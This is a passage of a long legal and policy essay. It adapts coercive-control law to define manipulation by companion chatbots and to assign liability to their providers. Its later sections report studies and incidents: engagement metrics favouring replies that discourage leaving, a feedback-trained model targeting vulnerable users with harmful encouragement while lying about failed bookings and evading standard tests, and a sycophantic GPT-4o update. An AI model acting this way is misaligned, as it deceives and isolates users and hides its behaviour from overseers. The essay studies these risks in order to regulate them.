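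The statutory effects cover more behavior than the Scottish Government had in mind. Its notes illustrate dependence with someone who keeps a partner from having money or forces them to leave a job, and isolation with an abuser who controls access to a phone, refuses to allow visits or deliberately fails to pass on messages. In each example, the abuser blocks, forces or withholds something. The statutory words don't require this, so they would also cover someone who isolated a partner by talking her out of seeing people.

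### Barratt, Conlon and Challen

Without a statutory definition, English judges had to work out what the offense covered, and they did not agree about violence. In *Barratt* (2017), the Court of Appeal found that 30 months, before the reduction for a guilty plea, was an appropriate sentence because of a sustained period of "violent and controlling conduct". The judges evidently thought violence was part of the offense. In *Conlon*, later the same year, the court said the offense targeted psychological abuse in which one partner dominates the other "without necessarily or frequently using threats or violence".

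*Challen* (2019) was an appeal against a murder conviction. Sally Challen had killed her husband in 2010, and campaigners argued that he had controlled her money and friendships and humiliated her for years. Stark gave expert evidence at the appeal. The court quashed the conviction, and prosecutors later accepted a plea of manslaughter. In explaining the 2015 offense, Lady Justice Hallett described a pattern of abuse whose individual elements are "not necessarily unlawful in themselves".

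Wiener argues that these differences matter in practice. Robert Conlon had punched his partner in the head, kicked her and pulled her by the hair to stop her leaving. Prosecutors charged him with one assault, from a different episode, and left most of the other violence uncharged. In *Berenger* (2019) the court said prosecutors should charge violence separately. Wiener objects that this recreates the old problem, because a victim has to tie each assault to a date, and a slap that kept her obedient for a month looks trivial when a court considers it alone.

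The judgments are closer than Wiener's account might suggest. The word "necessarily" in *Conlon* and *Challen* allows for violence. *Barratt* and *Conlon* were about sentences and *Challen* was about murder, so none of these courts had to rule on what "controlling or coercive" means. Still, the uncertainty affected charging. Wiener cites official statistics that half of the people prosecuted for the offense in 2018 were also charged with common assault and battery, and the Home Office could not tell why prosecutors were charging as they did.

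The CPS now lists assault and sexual assault among the behavior that can make up the offense, and it tells prosecutors to charge individual incidents as well, especially the more serious ones. It borrows a test for recognizing control from police guidance. One person sometimes decides for both in many relationships, but in an abusive one those decisions become "rules that, when broken, lead to consequences for the victim". Prosecutors do not have to prove that a consequence followed, because the fear of one can be just as powerful.

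### The enforcement record

Stark and Hester report that courts convicted 59 people of the English offense in its first eight months, up to the end of August 2016. Wiener cites BBC figures from 33 police forces, which show 7,034 arrests and 1,157 cases that led to charges up to July 2018. That is about one charged case for every six arrests, almost the same proportion as in the first 18 months.

A 2021 Home Office review of the offense found that 85 percent of the cases recorded in 2018/19 ended because of "evidential difficulties". Wiener also cites an academic study in which the charge rate was half that for other domestic abuse offenses. In the year to March 2022, prosecutors brought 1,925 defendants to court for controlling or coercive behavior, while an estimated 1.7 million women experienced domestic abuse. That is about 0.1 percent, not the 0.001 percent Wiener gives. Many of those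 women will have experienced other kinds of abuse, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall.

Police in England and Wales now record the offense far more often, with 49,557 cases in the year to March 2025, about 6 percent of all domestic abuse crimes. ONS suggests that officers may have become better at recognizing it. A change to the counting rules in 2023 makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

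Charges have not kept up with recorded offenses. Swansea Bay News' *Local forces top the table* reports an analysis of charge rates almost ten years after Parliament passed the law. Even in the two forces that improved most, only 8.65 percent (Dyfed-Powys) and 11.16 percent (South Wales) of recorded offenses led to a charge or summons. Most domestic abuse cases that reach court end in conviction. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) reports 44,688 convictions from 61,104 prosecutions in the year to March 2026, or 73 percent, though that figure combines every type of domestic abuse crime.

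Holyrood's *Domestic abuse charges up by 14 per cent* reports 2,815 charges under Scotland's 2018 Act in a single year, 39 percent more than in the year before. That is a large number compared with the English prosecutions, since Scotland has only about five and a half million people. But it does not prove that the Scottish wording is easier to enforce. Scotland's offense was meant to combine assaults, threats and controlling behavior in one charge, so its total includes violence that English prosecutors might have charged as assault. The Scottish figure also counts charges that police reported to prosecutors, which is an earlier stage than prosecution.

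New South Wales has the weakest record so far. BOCSAR's *Coercive Control Monitoring Report December 2025*, from the state's crime statistics bureau, counts 473 incidents and 22 charges in the law's first 18 months. Courts had finalized five of the charges. Prosecutors withdrew four, and the fifth ended in a guilty plea and a sentence served in the community. BOCSAR's *Coercive Control Monitoring Report March 2025* covers the first 223 events that police recorded. Police laid no charges in 127 and charged only other offenses in another 91.

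The requirement to prove intent may be part of the reason, but these figures cannot show it. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a guide for judges, notes that the offense covers only conduct since July 2024, so police could not use the longer histories of abuse that many victims have. In SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges*, Jackie Fitzgerald, who heads the statistics bureau, blamed the "complexity of investigating and prosecuting" this kind of abuse. Six months after the law began, the Implementation and Evaluation Taskforce (2024), which oversees it, had found no major problems, though it wanted more public education.

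### Critics of criminalization

Some researchers who accept Stark's description of abuse never wanted a new crime. Julia Tolmie, a New Zealand law professor, was among those who doubted that police and courts could prove a continuing course of conduct, and warned that they would need even more testimony from victims. Sandra Walklate and Kate Fitz-Gibbon, criminologists, doubt that more law is the answer to partner abuse. Stark and Hester report that Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon also feared officials would equate coercive control with psychological abuse and leave violence out of it. *Conlon* suggests that they had reason to worry. Nicola Padfield, a criminal lawyer, thought the English offense would only make it harder to decide what to charge.

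Another fear was that abusive men would accuse the women they abused. By the time Stark and Hester wrote in 2018, police had charged only one woman under section 76. In New South Wales, women are 94 percent of the recorded victims. Legislators there still took the risk seriously, and the required review must examine whether police are mistaking victims for perpetrators and how the law affects Aboriginal people.

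Supporters reply that the offense was meant to add to the law on assault. A small group of persistent abusers can account for dozens or hundreds of contacts with police and other services, and a charge that covers the whole history could justify the effort of stopping them. Stark and Hester saw no sign by 2018 that police had begun to neglect other cases. They also thought the law had already led newspapers and broadcasters to pay more attention to the loss of dignity and freedom when they described abuse. They accepted that it was too early to know whether women were safer.

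The enforcement figures since then mostly support Tolmie's point that the crime is hard to prove, but part of the difficulty comes from the wording. English law makes the victim's fear or distress an element of the crime, and she is usually the best witness to it. The CPS tries to rely less on her testimony by using phone records, bank statements, medical notes and evidence that she has dropped out of clubs or lost touch with relatives. In New South Wales, prosecutors have to describe the kinds of behavior and the period over which it took place, but they need not prove the details of any specific incident as they would if it were charged separately.

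The objections to imprisonment and policing would not apply to a definition that regulators used for products. Tolmie's point about evidence would still apply, although chatbot conversations leave a written record, which is rare in marriages.

### Why Scotland's wording transfers best

Section 2 of the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* is the best wording to borrow, largely because it defines abusive behavior separately from the intent or recklessness required for guilt, which is in section 1. A court can apply the section 2 definition by considering what effects the behavior was likely to have. A drafter can therefore borrow that definition and decide separately what a provider must have known or intended to be liable.

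The other texts are less suitable. Section 76 would exclude Ruth, who felt no alarm or distress, and it leaves its central phrase undefined. The New South Wales offense and the 2012 definition both depend on someone's purpose. California's law does not, but its phrase "free will" would give little guidance to an engineer deciding whether to release a model.

Two additions would improve the Scottish text. The first is New South Wales's express requirement that a court consider "the totality of the behaviours" when it decides whether conduct was abusive. Scotland's law implies this by referring to a course of behavior, but a drafter should state it explicitly because the evidence may be forty harmless-looking messages. The second is the idea of the victim's best interests, which comes from the English defense. It would be hard to establish what a chatbot believed about those interests, but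 an outsider can still judge whether its behavior served them.

Section 2's list of effects also covers innocent behavior, a weakness that matters more outside a criminal court. Things people do for each other often cause dependence and isolation, and the Scottish Act relies on section 1 and the reasonableness defense to exclude the innocent cases. A definition that borrowed the list without some version of that defense would cover a man who stops his wife, who has dementia, from going out alone at night.

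## Rewriting the legal elements for an AI system and its provider

The Scottish Parliament wrote its definition of abusive behavior for partners and ex-partners. To apply it to a chatbot, a drafter has to decide how to rewrite each element for software that sends the messages and a company that controls the software. McGlynn and colleagues did part of this work by comparing chatbot behavior with the English offense in section 76. They found that the elements about conduct and its effect fit fairly well, but those about the relationship and the guilty mind do not.

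### Conduct and effect

Section 76 covers repeated or continuous behavior, and a companion chatbot that talks to someone every day easily qualifies. McGlynn and colleagues think the behavior could also be "controlling or coercive", because some chatbots put emotional pressure on their users.

Counting occasions is less useful for software than for people. Scotland requires at least two, which is a meaningful threshold when each occasion is an assault or a threat. A chatbot can send two messages in a few seconds, so a minimum number would exclude almost nothing. A better test is whether the messages form a pattern.

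A drafter also has to decide whether to attribute a course of conduct to the model or to the service. A husband remains the same person throughout, but a provider may replace the model behind a chatbot partway through. If each model counted separately, the provider could end a course of conduct by releasing an update. The user still sees one companion with the same name and memories, so the law should attribute the conduct to the service and treat it as continuous when the model changes.

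The serious effect element fits less well than McGlynn and colleagues suggest. They rely partly on examples of social isolation in government guidance. Those examples show disruption to daily life, but the Act also requires serious alarm or distress, which Ruth did not feel.

### The relationship

Section 76 applies only to people who are "personally connected". McGlynn and colleagues find that, of the possible connections, only an "intimate personal relationship" could conceivably describe a user and a chatbot. They think a court is unlikely to accept that description, and that perhaps it should not.

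The intimate-relationship element fails whether a prosecutor names the chatbot or the company. The law doesn't recognize a chatbot as a person who could be party to a relationship, even though some users call theirs a boyfriend or a wife. It does recognize the company as a person, but the company is not in an intimate relationship with anyone.

The relationship requirement keeps the offense from covering pushy salespeople and quarreling neighbors, so deleting it would be risky. For chatbots, a test based on the likely effects on the user can limit the offense in the same way. A few exchanges with a bank's customer service bot are very unlikely to make anyone dependent on it, but months of nightly conversation with a chatbot might. This approach also covers people who become attached to a general-purpose assistant, without requiring a legal definition of "companion".

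### Finding a defendant

A chatbot cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, but a company can be one. When an English statute makes it an offense for "a person" to do something, "person" normally includes companies.

Companies can also be guilty as accessories if they knowingly help someone else commit a crime. When a stalker plans his crime with a chatbot's help, the stalker is the main offender. But McGlynn and colleagues point out that when the chatbot itself pressures a user, there is no human offender for the company to have helped. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the company itself committed the offense.

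For offenses that require a guilty mind, English courts have traditionally looked for it in a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, says in *Corporate criminal liability* that in practice this means a small number of directors and senior managers. The rule makes large companies harder to prosecute than small ones, because their senior managers may have little to do with daily operations. If a chatbot's behavior results from design choices by several teams, there may be no single director with a guilty mind.

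Autonomous software also makes it harder to prove what a defendant knew. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company whose AI system sends investors messages that nobody checks first. No employee knows that some of them are false, so prosecutors would struggle to prove an offense that requires knowledge (PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*).

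Vicarious liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong, does not solve the problem. Criminal courts use it only in exceptional cases, such as when a shop owner is held responsible for what an employee did. A court would first have to find that the chatbot had committed the crime and had the required mental state, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask what a chatbot intended or ought to have known.

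Civil law has the same limit. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts whose statements on technology do not bind the courts, concluded that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). An employer could therefore be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of AI, but not for the AI itself.

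The taskforce identified duties that an organization cannot pass on, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI system harmed a patient, the hospital would probably be liable even if it had used the system carefully. A hospital that gave its patients a companion chatbot might be liable in this way. It is much less clear that an ordinary app company owes its users such a duty.

### The new rule on senior managers

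McGlynn and colleagues describe the law as it stood on 9 March 2026, but the law has since changed. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, a company commits any offense that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The head of a chatbot product could qualify without being a director.

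According to *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026), the same rule previously applied only to certain economic crimes, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. A commentary on Mondaq explains that prosecutors do not have to show that the company approved of or knew about the manager's conduct, and that they can still use the older directing-mind rule.

Section 250 is a large change for companies in general, but it does little to help prosecute coercive control by chatbots. Prosecutors still need a person who committed every element of the offense. Under section 76, the head of product would need a personal connection with the user. The Scottish offense has the same obstacle. Section 250 could matter more for offenses without a relationship requirement, such as harassment, if a manager approved a design despite knowing how it would affect people.

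Many chatbot providers are based outside the UK. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the section covers certain foreign companies. The section excludes conduct that takes place entirely abroad, unless the company would have been guilty had it done the same itself. If a manager in California approved a design and a user in Leeds received the messages, a court would have to decide where the conduct took place.

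### The British Gas case

Harassment law in England and Wales avoids two of these difficulties. It does not require an intimate relationship, and it covers defendants who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment. In a 2009 case against British Gas, the Court of Appeal considered how this law applies to automated conduct.

Ms. Ferguson stopped being a British Gas customer in May 2006. From August until the following January, the company sent her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies. She spent many hours trying to stop them, and the company's chairman did not answer her letters. When she sued, British Gas asked the courts to throw out her claim before trial.

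The company argued that she should not have taken the letters as seriously as letters from a person, because a computer had produced them. The judges rejected this, replying that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009), a blog post on the judgment, quotes Lord Justice Sedley, who thought it would be remarkable if becoming a company protected a business "from legal liabilities which a natural person cannot evade".

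British Gas also argued that Ferguson had to name either a directing mind who knew about the letters or an employee for whom the company was responsible. The court provisionally thought that a company knows what its employees know, even if top management has never heard of the case. Ferguson did not have to prove actual knowledge anyway, because it was enough that the company ought to have known (5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*).

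The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, not that British Gas had harassed anyone. The judges did not examine corporate responsibility in detail because the lawyers had not cited all the relevant cases. They also warned against assuming that a rule about one Act applies to another, as Solicitors Journal notes.

Ferguson received threatening letters and complained about them repeatedly, whereas Ruth was glad to receive her chatbot's friendly messages. Ferguson's case therefore gives little support for calling friendly messages a legal wrong, though it does support treating automated messages as the company's own conduct.

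### What a provider ought to know

McGlynn and colleagues expect it to be hard to prove what a provider knew or ought to have known. They may be too pessimistic about what it ought to have known. The English test for this depends on the information a person has, and a chatbot provider can have far more than a husband does. It knows what it trained the model to do and how the model behaved in tests, and it may also have usage statistics and complete conversations.

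Some providers have publicly described relevant weaknesses. Replika, a companion app, acknowledges that its feedback system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy". It claims only that one of its safety methods worked reasonably well in short contexts. Companion apps encourage long conversations, and OpenAI has written that its safeguards can become less reliable in them (cited in Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027, *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*).

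Such statements show that a provider knew of a general risk, but not that it knew about a particular user. Suppose tests suggest that one regular user in a thousand will stop confiding in other people, and the app has two million regular users. The provider should expect about 2,000 people to be affected, even if it cannot name any of them. That knowledge might not satisfy section 76, which concerns the effect on one victim, but it would be enough for an engineer to decide whether to release the model.

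A provider can also store data without knowing what is in it. Its employees may never have read Ruth's forty messages, though a reasonable company might have checked a sample of conversations or used software to look for patterns. A legal test that considers only the information a provider actually has rewards companies that do no testing and delete their logs. A drafter should instead ask what the provider would have learned from reasonable testing and monitoring.

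The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar approach to false statements by chatbots. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court assessing negligence should look at whether decisions in design, testing and deployment were careless, rather than at the output itself. But nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) notes that the standard of care is unclear because these products are so new.

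### Vulnerability that emerges during use

A provider could test its chatbot on people it knows to be vulnerable and still miss someone like Ruth. Teo and colleagues argue that the law usually identifies vulnerable people in advance, by their membership in certain groups, by limited capacities such as those of children, or by situations such as buying goods. But a companion chatbot can make a user vulnerable through the relationship itself, as Ruth's did.

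Teo and colleagues see a problem for any rule that relies on foresight, because dependence varies from person to person, develops slowly and is hard to trace to one cause. They also point out that users supply much of the feedback that trains these systems, which makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible.

The argument about foresight is strongest on the day of release. Nobody could have known then that Ruth would lose touch with her sister. But she mentioned her sister and two friends in the first week, and the provider could have noticed that she later stopped talking about them while using the app more. What a provider ought to know should therefore grow as the conversation continues. The argument about feedback is weaker, because users do not decide that the provider will train on their approval.

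A duty to notice such changes would require the provider to examine intimate conversations, but Scotland's law lists monitoring someone's daily life as a sign of abuse. Automated checks would let fewer employees read private messages, but the checks would have to compare conversations over weeks. According to McGlynn and colleagues, Replika's filter sorts messages into five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. A message telling Ruth that it is fine to stay in would presumably count as safe every time.

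### Adapting the best-interests defense

The English defense requires both a sincere belief and reasonable behavior. A company's sincere belief that its app is good for people proves very little, so the reasonableness requirement is more useful.

In one of Smakman's scenarios, a mental wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned but fails to notice that a user is getting worse. She becomes dependent and withdraws from other people. The provider might reply that nightly conversations help anxious users, and that the assistant was right to tell her to avoid stressful parties.

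The provider should have to show that the conduct was likely to help this user, not just that customers feel better on average. It would need evidence other than its engagement figures, because return visits could rise whether she was recovering or becoming dependent. It should also have to show that it could not have achieved the same benefit with less dependence, for example by helping her attend a small gathering. Finally, it should have had some way to notice if she was getting worse and direct her to professional help.

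Marketing the product as a wellbeing app should count for little. Smakman explains that an assistant sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" probably falls outside the UK's rules on medical devices, which apply only to products with a medical purpose. A provider that has avoided those rules should not be able to claim a health benefit without evidence.

Criminal prosecutors have to disprove the defense, but a product standard would be fairer if the provider had to prove its justification, because the provider has test results that the user lacks. Smakman notes that UK data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of how an assistant worked in their case.

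There is a danger of paternalism here. Teo and colleagues stress that many people benefit from companion chatbots, and that choosing one can be an exercise of autonomy. An observer should not be able to call an AI friend contrary to the user's interests just because they dislike the idea. The record can help, because people often tell a chatbot what they want. If Ruth said in the first week that she hoped to make friends in her new city, an observer could judge the later messages against that aim.

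### Building the working definition

The Scottish list of five relevant effects provides the core of a definition, although only three of them need to remain.

| Scottish effect | Working definition | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence or subordination | "make a user dependent" | A chatbot can make someone dependent without giving orders |
| Isolation | "cut them off from other support" | Almost unchanged |
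| Control or monitoring of daily life | Omitted | Any chatbot with a memory keeps track of a user's life |
| Restricted freedom | "obstruct their leaving" | Software cannot lock a door, but it can make a conversation or subscription hard to end |
| Fear, humiliation or punishment | Omitted | These matter here when they cause one of the other effects |

Because of these omissions, the definition does not cover a chatbot that insults a user until she deletes the app, even though it has treated her badly. Harassment law fits that case better. If the insults convince her that nobody else would want her company, they are likely to isolate her, and the definition applies.

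"A course of conduct by an AI system" replaces behavior toward a partner. It doesn't require a minimum number of occasions or a relationship.

The effects must be ones "a reasonable observer of the whole record would expect". This combines Scotland's reasonable-person test with the New South Wales requirement to consider behavior in its totality. Like a Scottish court, the observer should take account of the particular user, including any vulnerability that appeared during the conversations. To limit hindsight, the observer should read the messages without knowing what happened to the user afterwards.

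The conduct must also be something "that serves engagement", a requirement with no equivalent in Scottish law. An investigator would have to establish whether the behavior tends to increase use, rather than what the chatbot wanted. The evidence could come from the training targets, or from checking whether users return more often after such replies. The clause would exclude a travel assistant that kept giving someone the wrong bus times until she gave up her weekly club, because the fault that isolated her did nothing for engagement. But it excludes fewer cases than it may appear to, since people who depend on a chatbot generally use it more.

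The definition therefore depends heavily on its last clause, "that the user's own interests do not justify", which adapts the English defense and makes justification part of the definition. A chatbot might encourage a woman to stop answering messages from a violent ex-partner, and to call it whenever she is tempted to reply. That could make her use the chatbot more and depend on it more, but her safety would justify the advice.

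With these changes, manipulation is a course of conduct by an AI system that meets three conditions. First, a reasonable observer of the whole record would expect it to make a user dependent, cut them off from other support, or make it harder for them to leave. Second, it serves engagement. Third, the user's own interests do not justify it.

A Scottish conviction also requires that the conduct was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and that the accused acted with intent or recklessness. The working definition leaves out these requirements because they help a court decide whether someone deserves punishment. A critic could object that without a harm requirement, the definition covers conduct that hurts nobody. Susser and colleagues would reply that damaging a person's autonomy is itself a harm. Even if they are right, that harm may be too slight for a court to punish or compensate.

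### Manipulation and liability

Suppose two providers release chatbots that send Ruth the same forty messages. The first provider tested its model on simulated lonely users for months and found no problem. It also monitored real conversations and corrected the model as soon as a pattern appeared. The second saw in its tests that return visits rose as users talked less about their friends, and it released the model anyway. The observer would reach the same conclusion about manipulation in both cases, but a court could reasonably hold only the second provider liable.

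Liability may also involve more than one company. An app developer might choose the companion's personality and set the engagement target, while another company supplies a model that tends to agree with users. English law sometimes allows a claim when several parties each breached a duty of care and materially contributed to one harm, even if no single contribution was enough to cause it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Claimants would still have to establish that each company owed them a duty.

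The user's own behavior can also affect a civil claim. The taskforce thinks a court could reduce the damages awarded to someone who knowingly followed dangerous advice from an AI system. Smakman warns that the law may expect users to have limited the harm when they could, so relying too heavily on an assistant could weaken their case. A user who became dependent on a chatbot might then receive less compensation because she kept using it.

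## How engagement targets can produce controlling behavior

The working definition can cover Ruth's case even though nobody at the company meant to isolate her. Even if no engineer asked for it, a chatbot could come to isolate someone through training on users' approval, product tests that keep whichever version retains the most users, or the character that designers write for it.

### From a metric to a reply

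A company can't train a chatbot directly on weekly usage, because that figure is only available days later and doesn't show which of several hundred replies raised it. Engineers therefore build proxy metrics that can score one reply at a time.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, and they built 15 versions of the model in pursuit of it. Annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. A separate reward model then learned to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is

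P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Other models learned from real users' behavior. One estimated how likely a user was to continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

The chat model wrote several replies to the same real conversation, and the engineers kept the best-scoring one for training if it passed a threshold. Next, they used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Then they ran a week-long A/B test, typically giving the new version to a random 10 percent of users.

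Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she has to go because her sister is calling. The reply could be "Have a nice chat", or it could be a question about whether Ruth is still upset over what her sister said last week. The question is more likely to get an answer within ten minutes. If this happens with enough users, the model could learn to bring up grievances whenever someone is about to leave, even though the scoring has no rule about sisters or leaving.

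Nie and colleagues report no such behavior, and the annotators' judgments, Meta's main training signal, may have discouraged it. But the response measures the researchers list as most significant would not have detected it. They cover features such as length, emojis, refusals and sentiment, and none concerns dependence or contact with other people. The measure of "preachy" replies might even have made things worse, since a reply that told Ruth to log off and talk to her family could count as preachy.

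Meta trained its models on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed. According to Carroll and colleagues' argument about horizons, this kind of training doesn't reward a model for changing what a user will be like next month. That is less reassuring because Meta also compared training methods and finished models using weekly tests, which add up seven days of user behavior. If something a model wrote on Monday made people need it more on Thursday, that model would do better in the test. The model wouldn't have to plan this, because Meta would be selecting on results from the whole week.

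### Two invented policies

Imagine that a provider tests two versions of a companion chatbot that differ only in what they do when a conversation winds down.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| When the user is about to leave | Suggests contacting a friend | Discourages leaving |
| Sessions per week | 5 | 6 |
| Minutes per session | 20 | 24 |
| Minutes per week | 100 | 144 |

A provider that chooses based on minutes will choose B, which leads by 44 percent. The calculation doesn't include isolation. The analyst who makes the choice sees the figures 100 and 144, and may never read a conversation.

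A different metric might not change the result. If users have at most one session a day, B also wins on days of use, by six to five. The example uses large gaps to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Meta's best results were gains of 8.8 percent in engagement breadth (how regularly people use the product) and 19.4 percent in engagement depth (how much active users do).

The provider could reverse the choice by penalizing the behavior. Suppose B discourages leaving in four of its six weekly sessions, and the provider subtracts p minutes from its score each time. B's score becomes 144 − 4p, so A scores higher once p is more than 11. But someone would first have to notice the behavior and define it well enough to count it. The provider would also have to accept 44 fewer minutes of use per person each week.

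We know why B scores higher in this example, but with a real product, 144 minutes might just mean that people enjoy the conversations more. A chatbot can also take time away from other people without using any tactic. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, although most had mainly used them for productivity.

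Companies were selecting for retention well before Meta published its method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform. A reward model trained on user interactions rejected low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

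### Training on user approval

User approval seems a safer target than minutes of use, because users can withhold it from replies that treat them badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users approve of replies that harm them. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

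The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In the second, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

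Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The AI therapist encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of the trip. In the third setting, the model left out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

Not every real user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users independent-minded and only a minority inclined to reward it. Even when that minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. Giving harmful encouragement to everyone would lose approval from the other 98 percent, so the highest total reward comes from treating the two groups differently.

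This result matters for a definition based on one user's whole record, because a provider that samples conversations at random would mostly see good behavior. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem either. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original model.

The attempted fixes only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered people away from making them, which is a subtler fault. This could be a problem for a regulator who bans specific tactics, because the model can learn another tactic that earns the same reward.

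The simulated users are the main limitation. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the setup were unrealistic, but argue that the problem could still arise if even a few real users respond in a similar way. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. The study therefore shows that approval can teach a model to exploit particular people, but not that it teaches a model to isolate them over several months.

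Later evidence has made parts of this more plausible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites experiments in which chatbots influenced real people, though the chatbots got their hidden objectives from researchers rather than learning them from ratings. Meta has trained models on signals from real users, including predicted thumbs-up reactions. The closest real counterpart to the experiment by Williams and colleagues came from OpenAI, about six months after the experiment's results were published.

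### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

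The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

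Product testing failed to stop the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the researchers' term for this kind of flattery, and users in a small A/B test liked the model. Managers gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about these events. Four employees said that people who tried this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say that return visits favored this update. If the employees are right, approval shaped the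 model in training, and retention was then one reason OpenAI selected it.

Withdrawing HH did not completely solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

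The episode is good evidence that ratings and product tests can favor behavior that a company's own guidelines discourage. It is weaker evidence about isolation, because the update was available for only a few days and OpenAI described the model agreeing with users, not trying to cut them off from other people. Agreement is still relevant, since Ruth's chatbot did much of its damage by agreeing with her.

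### Characters and scripts

A chatbot can also discourage people from leaving because that is how its character would behave. If a designer writes a companion who is lonely and devoted to the user, a model that plays the part convincingly may well plead with the user to stay, even if it was never rewarded for engagement. Meta's models got better at following character descriptions, with violations falling from 26.6 percent of replies in the second version to 5.8 percent in the eighth. This improves harmless characters, but it should also make a possessive boyfriend more convincing. Meta lets users create and share characters, so the person who wrote such a character may not work for Meta.

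*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companions might develop harmful traits and how those traits might cause harm. It analyzes four in detail: relationships without natural endpoints, vulnerability to the product being discontinued, high attachment anxiety (roughly, a fear of abandonment), and a tendency to make users feel protective. It links these and fourteen other traits to possible causes, including engagement targets, commercial incentives, training data that expresses the trait, and designs that help users believe the companion has feelings.

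Friendships can fade when someone moves away or changes jobs, but software can keep a companion available indefinitely. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that he cared about his AI companion and worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. Other users have described feeling guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or letting it sit idle. Knox and colleagues suggest that traits like indefinite availability may reduce people's autonomy and damage their relationships with others. They point to a gentler design in some Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s that grew up, found a partner and left.

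Knox and colleagues say repeatedly that these causal paths are hypotheses. They chose traits their group found plausibly harmful, drawing partly on science fiction, and they propose randomized trials to test the connections. Their definition of harm, which would help with such a trial, compares the user's situation with a world without the companion and with one in which its designers had been more responsible. A jealous companion could then count as harmful if it isolated someone whom a more responsibly designed one would not have isolated. With the second comparison, no one has to guess how lonely Ruth would have been in a new city without a chatbot.

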